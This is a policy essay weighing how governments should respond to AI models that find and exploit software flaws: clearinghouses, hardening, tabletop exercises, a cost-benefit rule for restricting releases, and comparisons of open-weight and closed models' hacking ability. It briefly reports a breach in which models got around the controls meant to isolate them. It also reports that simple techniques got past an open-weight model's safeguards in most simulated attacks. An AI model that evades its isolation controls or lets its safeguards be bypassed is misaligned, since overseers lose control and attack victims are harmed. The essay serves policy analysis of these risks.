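When models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, someone has to decide which to fix first. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse to do this, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies take part voluntarily, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains.

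The clearinghouse first coordinates scanning, so that teams don't all search the same software and leave the rest unsearched. It then checks that the reported flaws are real, because models sometimes invent them. Next it ranks the real flaws by urgency, and finally it helps get patches to the organisations that need them. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle relied on existing legal powers and had already begun to take in and rank reports. The number of machines patched would be a better measure of success than the fact that reports are being taken in and ranked.

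*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, had criticised the plan in June because the order set no procedure for disclosing the flaws that models find. It also objected that the order encouraged developers to notify the government in advance, but not the defenders who would have to respond, and that the large number of new reports would arrive through channels designed for the pace of human researchers. disclose.io works on this problem and so has an interest in the criticism, but the gap it described was real. A maintainer who receives hundreds of reports needs to know which are genuine and how long remains before they become public.

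A recent repair shows how much work a single case can take. Calif, a participant in a programme that OpenAI runs for open-source software, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by a coalition. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the flaws became public. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw and a second one that the coalition was also fixing. Since two groups of defenders found the same flaw at about the same time, an attacker might well have found it too.

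### Who pays for hardening, and OpenAI's blueprint

Big technology companies can afford to harden their own systems. CSIS wants Congress to fund the groups that can't, including open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that infrastructure operators have long lacked the money, staff and time for good defences.

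OpenAI has offered to cover part of the cost. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, commits $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, with training and technical support. The company aims for defenders to use this within six months, after which somebody will still have to pay. Water and electricity operators are among those with priority. Most of the support is OpenAI's own product, and a water utility may need a technician or a new control system more than a model. The company acknowledges that access without training is of little use, and it is running a pilot to train public-sector and water-system defenders.

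OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published on 21 October, sets out what governments should do. It argues that they should act during a "defender's window", while defenders can use advanced models to find and fix flaws and attackers don't yet have similar capabilities. Attackers will get those capabilities when they become widely available, but won't be able to exploit flaws that have already been fixed. Most of the assessments CSIS considered suggest that China either already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year, which gives some idea of how long the window might last.

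The argument is sound for any flaw that has been patched on every machine. It works less well for software as a whole, because programmers keep adding new flaws. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities in over 10 per cent of cases. The attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn used weaknesses that defenders already knew about, so faster patching and better passwords would help the victims of such attacks more than a model that discovers zero-days.

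In the blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users. Some of these duties would be passive, such as requiring a hospital to strengthen its logins. Others could be active. For example, requiring a hosting company to meet a security standard before it could offer a model would put a condition on the model's use. A government could therefore adopt the whole blueprint as cyber defence and still end up restricting models.

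The company bases its case partly on the Hugging Face breach, in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells models to defenders, and smaller competitors may find stricter standards harder to meet. But CSIS, which has no models to sell, also recommends giving defenders AI tools and investing in weak sectors. McKinney and Python argue that basic precautions by the developers would probably have prevented the recent breaches. If so, requiring developers to secure their own tests would address such incidents more directly than hardening other systems.

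### Limits on what hardening can do

Defenders can't simply copy attackers' use of AI, as the UK NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues. An attacker's agent can break things and try again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does the damage an attacker might have done. Raieste and colleagues similarly write that AI has made attacks cheaper, while defenders still have to be lawful, reliable and right.

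Timing is a more serious problem. CSIS expects severe vulnerability until organisations have fully deployed new defences, and reports that the best results so far come from pilots and other controlled settings. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says AI could shift the balance towards defenders in the longer term if investment and coordination continue. Both can be right, because a country may be in more danger over the next year but safer in five. A government in that position might want both to harden its systems and to delay a model's release.

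### RAND's framework for choosing a tool

Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) wrote *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* for the research organisation RAND to help US policymakers prepare for AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. They accepted that nobody knew exactly what such systems would be able to do or when. They provided questions to guide officials' decisions rather than a rule that assigns a response to each kind of attack. The questions cover seven areas of policy: work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

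A hypothetical case shows why choosing among these tools is difficult. A gang in another country has downloaded an open-weight model and is using it to attack hospitals for ransom. The government needs intelligence first, because most of the other tools depend on knowing who is in the gang and where they are. Export controls on the model are too late, since the gang already has it. The model's developer can't switch off the gang's copy, though a cloud company might be able to cut off the computers it runs on. Financial investigators may be able to trace or block the ransom. Criminal charges matter only if the gang's members travel or the host country arrests them, which diplomats could ask it to do. The military could disrupt the gang's servers, but it might hit the wrong ones or provoke retaliation.

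Now suppose the gang is using a model hosted by an American company. That company could close the accounts the same day, and the government might not need to do much more. The right response depends as much on how the attacker gets access to the model as on how capable the model is, so a trigger based only on capability could lead to the wrong action.

Officials can use guiding questions in cases nobody foresaw. The questions also leave officials a great deal of discretion, since two people could answer them carefully and choose different tools.

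Hodgson and colleagues recommended more wargames, more AI expertise and access within government, stronger infrastructure, and responsible use of AI in cyber defence. These are all passive responses that would be useful however quickly AI advanced. They have become more urgent since June, when RAND (2026) reported that novices could use AI agents to carry out offensive cyber operations.

### The European exercises

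In a tabletop exercise, participants decide how to respond to an invented crisis while the organisers study their discussion. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises developed jointly by RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They ran one each with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

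The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the state had publicly supported and funded. Criminals were exploiting the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government had some control because it could pressure the developer. But doing so meant admitting a failure and harming a company it had promoted as a national asset. Officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.

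In the second turn, the organisers introduced an open-weight competitor that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. The government lost the control it had in the first turn, because attackers could switch to the competitor if FlowGPT were restricted. Of the responses in the table above, early access and withdrawal achieve little against a model that anyone can download, but hardening, prosecution and cooperation with other countries still work.

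The officials were poorly prepared for hardening too. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Participants also found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings. This finding is a fair criticism of warnings addressed to everyone, such as the Five Eyes statement.

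### Why the officials wanted thresholds agreed beforehand

Participants had no clear triggers for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent their time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding. Agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance therefore became one of their priorities. Such thresholds may also help when the company involved is a national champion, as in the scenario, because ministers who have publicly backed it will be tempted to call a crisis a routine problem. That would be harder if they had committed to a definition of a crisis before they knew whose model was involved.

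These escalation thresholds differ from the ones that developers use for their models. When the pace and scale of attacks cross an escalation threshold, the government treats them as a national emergency. The threshold doesn't determine whether to restrict the model, and it can't help a government decide when to stop a release, because the attacks that would cross it come only after somebody has the model.

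Someone also has to assess whether a threshold has been met. The participants asked for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and for better information-sharing by developers. Governments could secure that information-sharing through the terms of public funding and procurement. If the developer supplies all the evidence, it has a large influence on whether the government decides that its threshold for intervening has been met.

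### What an exercise can prove

The European exercises are good evidence that these officials lacked plans, data and an agreed definition of a crisis, but much weaker evidence about which response would work. Between 45 and 60 people took part, all in the same scenario, and the organisers had decided in advance that the second turn would remove the government's control over the model. The government's failure to regain that control reflects the scenario they wrote and is not evidence of how likely such a rival is.

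RAND researchers have been cautious about similar exercises of their own. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants advised the US president on a massive cyberattack. The participants preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. The researchers used the runs to identify questions, capabilities and plans that a government would need. They deferred judgements about the best policy until they had run the same scenario many more times.

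Their result also points to a weakness in thresholds based only on the scale of an attack. Once an attack crossed such a threshold, ministers could know that they faced an emergency but still disagree about who caused it, and the right response might depend mostly on who did.

*Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July, in which members of two House committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI agent that played Beijing was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An AI opponent makes a scenario easier to repeat, but one trained on past operations may not reflect new ones.

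None of these exercises tested whether a threshold agreed beforehand improves decisions. To find out, organisers could run the same crisis many times, give a threshold to half of the groups, and have outside experts judge the responses. Some scenarios should include a false alarm, to test whether having a threshold makes groups act too soon.

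## The arguments for waiting and for acting early

Hardly anyone in this debate wants governments to do nothing. People who argue for waiting mostly want governments to harden systems and gather evidence while holding off on active responses. Some of those who argue for speed want faster hardening.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wants the US to move quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that whoever first gets AI that can attack and defend software has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". A country that patches its systems before others attack them is much safer than one that starts later. Danzig thought the US defence establishment was content to be "reactive and passive", and wanted it to hire more experts, work closely with AI companies and adopt the technology faster. He prefers collaboration to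 regulation, but said that a government that doesn't work out how to exercise control now will be desperate to do so in a later crisis.

Others want governments to have the power to restrict models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Americans for Responsible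 Innovation, an advocacy group that sells no models, had already reached a similar view. Its *After Mythos* called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview responsible, but pointed out that little would compel the next developer to do the same.

Critics of restriction have different concerns. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that the June restrictions wasted time that defenders needed and damaged trust in American AI. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics worries in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a voluntary review could become a requirement that only large companies can meet. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case against restriction in the Knight First Amendment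 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want governments to invest in resilience, which is the capacity to withstand and recover from harm and includes hardening.

### The case for restricting early

An argument for restricting a model before it has done serious damage needs five premises:

1. Serious harm is likely enough.
2. It would come faster than a government can react.
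3. Nobody can recall a capability after its release.
4. Restriction would prevent a worthwhile share of the harm.
5. The government can judge these things competently.

The history of cyberattacks is the best objection to the claim that serious harm is likely. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts predicted that a sweeping cyber offensive would play a decisive role, but cyberattacks mattered fairly little. One reason, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, is that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) also finds that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, because attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules got in the way, and there weren't enough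 experts.

Sulmeyer still expects AI to make cyber operations much more powerful, because it eases the shortage of experts that has been the main limit on attackers. If that is right, the modest harm so far is a weaker guide to future harm than it seems, because it occurred while attackers were short of experts. The National Academies also expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term. CNAS gives one possible reason: attackers can run an expensive model against a single target, while defenders have to protect everything they own. It adds that the balance is "not predetermined" and that policy can shape it.

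Stout also objects that models get better at finding flaws incrementally, so any single release may add little risk. The figures in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), make this hard to accept. An AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported finds stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500. These counts depend partly on how hard people look, but the UK's Zero Energy tests also showed a jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Some releases clearly add a lot of capability, though neither measure shows how much harm follows.

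One argument for acting early is that lawmaking is slow. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, while in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But the executive branch can move much faster, as it did with the June order against Anthropic's models. Slow lawmaking is therefore a good reason to pass laws and build testing capacity early, but it isn't a reason for a government to use its powers early against any particular model.

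Open-weight models can't be recalled once they are released. A hosted model can be switched off, but that doesn't remove the exploits attackers have already built with it or restore the data they have stolen. Knowledge of how to build such models also spreads through published research and through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is acceptably safe for a particular use. The group admits that safety cases can't stop capabilities that spread without passing through a developer. The difficulty of recalling a model is therefore a reason to act before release, but acting against one developer may not achieve much if the capabilities spread by other routes.

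The argument is therefore weakest on the share of harm that restriction prevents. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that adversaries can match the best models within months. To hold capabilities back for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and ordinary paid access too, perhaps through licensing. The best reply is that a few months can make a big difference if defenders use them well. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

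Governments have trouble showing that they are competent to judge. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that its roundtables had identified a lack of "translation capacity" between AI developers and government, with oversight left largely to public bodies that are short of resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of an OpenAI proposal, found that most of what the proposed testing regime needs to work does not exist yet. A mistaken assessment would do limited damage under OpenAI's proposal, because an outside evaluator couldn't block a release, but under Anthropic's proposal it could help keep a model off the market.

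But if the government doesn't decide, the developer does, and developers have a commercial interest and room to interpret their own policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, without safeguards that some people thought the rating required. A government could also rely on outside experts. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests that an agency might be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Officials would then need less expertise, but someone would still have to decide which evaluators are good enough.

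### The case for waiting

The argument for holding off on restrictions has four premises:

1. The evidence of serious harm is thin.
2. It will improve with time.
3. Restriction has sure costs.
4. Powers created early outlast the reasons for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs a stronger justification for restricting activity when the harm is expected but hasn't happened yet, when the restriction falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or when officials use emergency powers to bypass normal lawmaking. The June order had all three features. It stopped ordinary customers from using a product because of what attackers might do with it, and the executive branch issued it alone.

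Amodei used to hold a version of this view. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so laws written then could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, including SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York. Amodei now thinks Mythos Preview has shown that "the risks are clearly here". The model is convincing evidence of dangerous capability, but the evidence of damage is much weaker, because the harm investigators have seen so far came mostly from cheaper tools and known flaws.

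The second premise has some support from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. According to Amodei, when the company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the very likely result is that minor requirements take up 95 per cent of its compliance work and some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is much harder to revise than a company policy. This is a reason to wait before writing detailed rules into law, but a weaker reason to delay giving an agency the power to act, especially if the agency can update the details.

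Evidence doesn't always improve fast enough to be useful, though. A test result describes one version of a model, and the next version may arrive before officials have finished discussing the result. Danzig told ChinaTalk that in a 1990s dispute over vaccinating some US troops against anthrax, some members of the Joint Staff wanted to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg dismissed the idea as a fantasy. A government that says it is waiting for better evidence should therefore be able to say what that evidence is, who is collecting it, and when it will arrive.

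The harms of restriction are easier to see. Ferren writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the June restrictions caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market and risked wasting the period in which American defenders had better tools than their adversaries. The restrictions also alarmed allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on US models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that efforts to keep models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from patching and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

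Much of this damage came from how the government acted. A review that is announced in advance, treats all developers alike and ends on a fixed date should cause less uncertainty than an order that arrives without warning. Ferren accepts targeted limits on China's access to advanced chips, and wants officials and companies to decide together, transparently and consistently, when to restrict capabilities. But even a well-run restriction would keep a useful tool from some defenders.

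Stout's warning about powers that outlast the reasons for them draws on the 1990s, when the US government controlled exports of encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting the authorities decode them. Stout says a review that relies on secret benchmarks can "grow teeth later", and that a future administration could use it to pressure developers over lawful content. Kapoor and Narayanan's more detailed account of the encryption controls adds that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and that courts and the executive branch eventually rolled the restrictions back. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

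The encryption case supports both sides, because the controls ended but lasted for years, which is a very long time in AI. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem either, since a government that creates powers during a crisis will probably draft them hastily and broadly. Amodei would limit the power to the four listed risks and protect developers against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework also includes the option of requiring an agency to go to court, with emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a judge upholds them.

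Safeguards like these can make it harder to stop a dangerous model. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent such a release. The word "imminently" matters because officials may be able to show that a model can break into hospitals long before they can show that somebody is about to use it that way.

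### A rule for weighing the two cases

The two arguments can be compared with four numbers. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm over some period, such as a year, if the government leaves the model unrestricted. *L* is the size of that harm in money, *e* is the share of it that a restriction would prevent, and *C* is the cost of restricting, including the attacks that succeed because defenders lost a useful tool. Without a restriction, the expected loss is *p × L*. With one, the government and the public pay *C* and still expect to lose *p × (1 − e) × L*. Restricting is better when

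*p × e × L > C*

Dividing both sides by *e × L* gives the probability a government would need before it acted:

*required p = C ÷ (e × L)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a serious attack would do $50 billion of damage and restricting the model would cost $1 billion. If the restriction would prevent 30 per cent of the damage, the government should act when it puts the probability of an attack above about 7 per cent. If the restriction would prevent only 5 per cent, because attackers could easily switch to another model, the required probability rises to 40 per cent. Two officials who agree about how dangerous the model is could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much of the damage the restriction would prevent.

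That describes much of the disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They disagree with Amodei mostly about how much harm a restriction would prevent and what else it would cause. Stout disputes *p* for any single release. Ferren is mainly concerned about *C*, including the damage to alliances, which is hard to quantify.

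The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill in Congress, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose *L* is $1 billion, *p* is 50 per cent and *e* is 0.3. The restriction would then prevent $150 million of damage on average, so a short delay costing $50 million would be worthwhile, but a restriction costing $1 billion would not. Deaths make the calculation harder, because officials have to decide how to weigh lives against money.

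Nobody can measure these four numbers well. The rule is still useful because it requires supporters of a restriction to say how much harm it would prevent, and opponents to say how unlikely they think an attack is. A government might reasonably act at a lower probability than the rule suggests if the possible harm is so large that the country would struggle to recover.

### False alarms and missed alarms

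A government can raise a false alarm by restricting a model that would have done little harm, or miss an alarm by failing to restrict one that goes on to do serious harm. In the invented example, a false alarm costs $1 billion. A missed alarm costs the damage the restriction would have prevented, minus the $1 billion the government saved by not restricting the model.

| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Cost of a false alarm | Net cost of a missed alarm | Required *p* |
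|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $1 billion | $14 billion | about 7% |
| 0.05 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 40% |
| 0.02 | $1 billion | nothing | 100% |

If a restriction prevents 30 per cent of the harm, the government could act on up to 14 false alarms for each real danger and at least break even. If it prevents 5 per cent, even two false alarms for each real danger would be too many. If it prevents only 2 per cent, the restriction costs as much as it saves even when an attack is certain, so no test result could justify it.

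Officials may not weigh the two mistakes this way. If they miss a real threat, the public sees hospitals shut down and asks who approved the model. A false alarm harms companies, as well as defenders who never find out which flaws they would have fixed with the model's help. This could lead officials to restrict too much. But ministers may be too slow to restrict a company's model when their government has promoted the company as a national asset, as in the European exercises.

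### What waiting buys and what it costs

So far the rule covers a single decision, made with today's evidence. The government could instead allow the release, test the model further and restrict it later if the results are bad. This avoids some false alarms. But *e* may fall in the meantime, because attackers get time to use the model, rivals catch up, or someone publishes an equally capable model.

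Suppose, still in the invented example, that *p* is 20 per cent and a restriction today would prevent 30 per cent of the harm. Restricting now prevents $3 billion of damage on average and costs $1 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. Now suppose that three months of testing would show for certain whether the model was going to lead to serious harm. There is an 80 per cent chance that it would not, in which case the government saves the cost of restricting. If *e₂* is the share of the harm that a restriction would still prevent after the three months, waiting is better when

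*(1 − p) × C > p × L × (e − e₂)*

The left side is the $0.8 billion the government expects to save by avoiding a false alarm. The right side is the protection it expects to lose by acting late. If *e* falls only from 0.30 to 0.25, that loss is $0.5 billion and the government should wait. If the developer publishes the weights and *e* falls to 0.05, the loss is $2.5 billion and the government should act now. The two sides are equal when *e* falls to 0.22.

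Waiting is most attractive when the government is close to undecided. If *p* is 7 per cent, *e* could fall from 0.30 almost to 0.03 before waiting became the worse choice. If *p* is 50 per cent, waiting becomes the worse choice once *e* falls below 0.28, because the tests would probably just confirm the danger. Real tests are less reliable than the one in this example, which further reduces the value of waiting. Waiting has no value if officials would make the same decision whatever the tests showed.

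How fast *e* falls depends mostly on whether anyone can download an equally capable model. It may fall slowly for a hosted model with no close rival. Ferren, writing in June, cited estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the best American ones, so a government that spent six months studying a model might have little left to restrict. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, the government's leverage disappeared between one turn and the next. Waiting can also improve a later restriction. If officials spend the time learning to check who is using a model, they may be able to block attackers without restricting defenders, which raises *e* and lowers *C*.

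A short delay before release can sometimes combine the advantages of waiting and acting early. Suppose a delay costs $0.1 billion and gives testers the same definite answer while *e* stays at 0.30. The government then restricts the model only if it is dangerous. The average net gain is $2.7 billion, compared with $2 billion for restricting the model immediately. That gain depends on the delay ending on time and on no rival releasing a similar model in the meantime. If officials keep extending the delay, its cost approaches that of a full restriction. Stout worries about this kind of drift.

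If hardening cuts the damage from a serious attack in half, to $25 billion, the probability needed to justify a restriction that prevents 30 per cent of that damage rises from about 7 to about 13 per cent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's claim that resilience "must become central" makes the most sense when *e* is low and likely to stay low, because hardening works whichever model the attacker uses. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), the National Academies' announcement of their findings, calls for a similar effort across society, with better software and faster responses to threats.

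Hardening is slow, however. Anthropic's framework warns that the most important investments take years and that nobody can make them during a crisis. Even Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at this work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A government might therefore agree with them about the long run and still want to delay a particular model for a few months, though the delay would be worth much less if nobody used it to patch anything.

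## Whether restricting a model reduces the danger

Restricting a model prevents only the harm that attackers can't do some other way. The share of harm prevented, *e* in the rule *p × e × L > C*, is small if attackers can switch to another model, open-weight models soon become as capable, or software built around a weaker model can raise it to the same capability. Defenders may also lose access to the model, which raises the cost, *C*.

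### Switching to another model

An attacker who loses access to one company's model can try another's. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By 30 April, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at expert-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview was therefore the only known model at that level for about three weeks.

A rival model helps an attacker only if the attacker can get it to comply with harmful requests. During the June suspension of Anthropic's models, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. But only vetted users could get that version, so it could replace Mythos 5 for some defenders without helping attackers much.

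Some models are much easier to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. Attackers can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job, so restricting a well-protected model achieves little once a poorly protected one is equally capable.

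### How far behind open-weight models are

On 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into exploits, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

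The agencies also used The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65 per cent. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

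The agencies turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what the public could do with those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its overall cyber rating is uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

Another way to measure the gap is by how much earlier a closed model reached the same level. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that open-weight models had matched those jumps and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

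| Open-weight model | Weights published | Comparable closed model | Gap | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 months and just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | nearly 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | nearly 5 months | AISI |

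CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap for GLM-5.3 than the table does. The difference may be mostly because the two gaps are measured to different dates. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says Barry compared the best open-weight model in October with the closed models of six to seven months before, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 in August.

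The gap in general ability can be much shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights. Estimating the hacking gap from general benchmarks would therefore have given less than half the gap that AISI found. One possible reason is that Moonshot had deliberately made the model worse at hacking.

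### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training material

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Moonshot announced the curbs when it introduced the model in October. The company had removed cybersecurity-related material from the model's training while trying to preserve its general programming skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that pushed the limits of cyber capability further, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

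On Moonshot's own hacking test, the filtered model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unfiltered version and 33 per cent for the previous model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations. This would be expected if much of a model's hacking ability comes from being good at programming. People who download the weights could also try to restore some of the lost skill with further training.

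AISI's December tests suggest that the filtered model is still dangerous. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 succeeded in two. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version that Mythos 5 nearly completed. These differences are too small to show which model is better. Neither model could solve Zero Energy, and none of the networks had human defenders. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

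In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, but five months later anyone in the world could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

### Software built around a weaker model

Models usually work inside other software that gives them tools, checks their output and lets several copies share what they find. Attackers may be able to make up for a weaker model by improving this software. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which can run on a laptop, and a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws.

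The complete system, which included conventional bug-finding tools and material the researchers had prepared by hand, found all nine flaws. Without the handmade material, the model found none by the stricter measure, which required making the program crash. It pointed to the right line of code for two, but correctly identified the type of flaw for only one.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability belongs to the whole system, so restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. They also discuss a rival reading, in which restricting better models would still hold back an ordinary attacker, because the complete system took months of expert work and the small model alone would give that attacker nothing. They reply that governments are mainly worried about states and organised criminals, who have experts, and that anyone can use this kind of software once somebody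 publishes it.

The experiment fits the rival interpretation better. Conventional tools found almost all the flaws, and another part of the system had already found the one credited to the model. The researchers adjusted the system over five versions to find these same nine flaws, so they don't claim it would do as well on other programs. They also didn't test a frontier model on the same task, so the result can't show that good software makes up for a weak model.

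Riegler and colleagues cite stronger evidence for their view from a study of a system called AgentFlow. On a set of 89 tasks, the same model succeeded between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the software around it. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical. But that took 192 specialised AI processors running for seven days, which a state could afford much more easily than a lone criminal.

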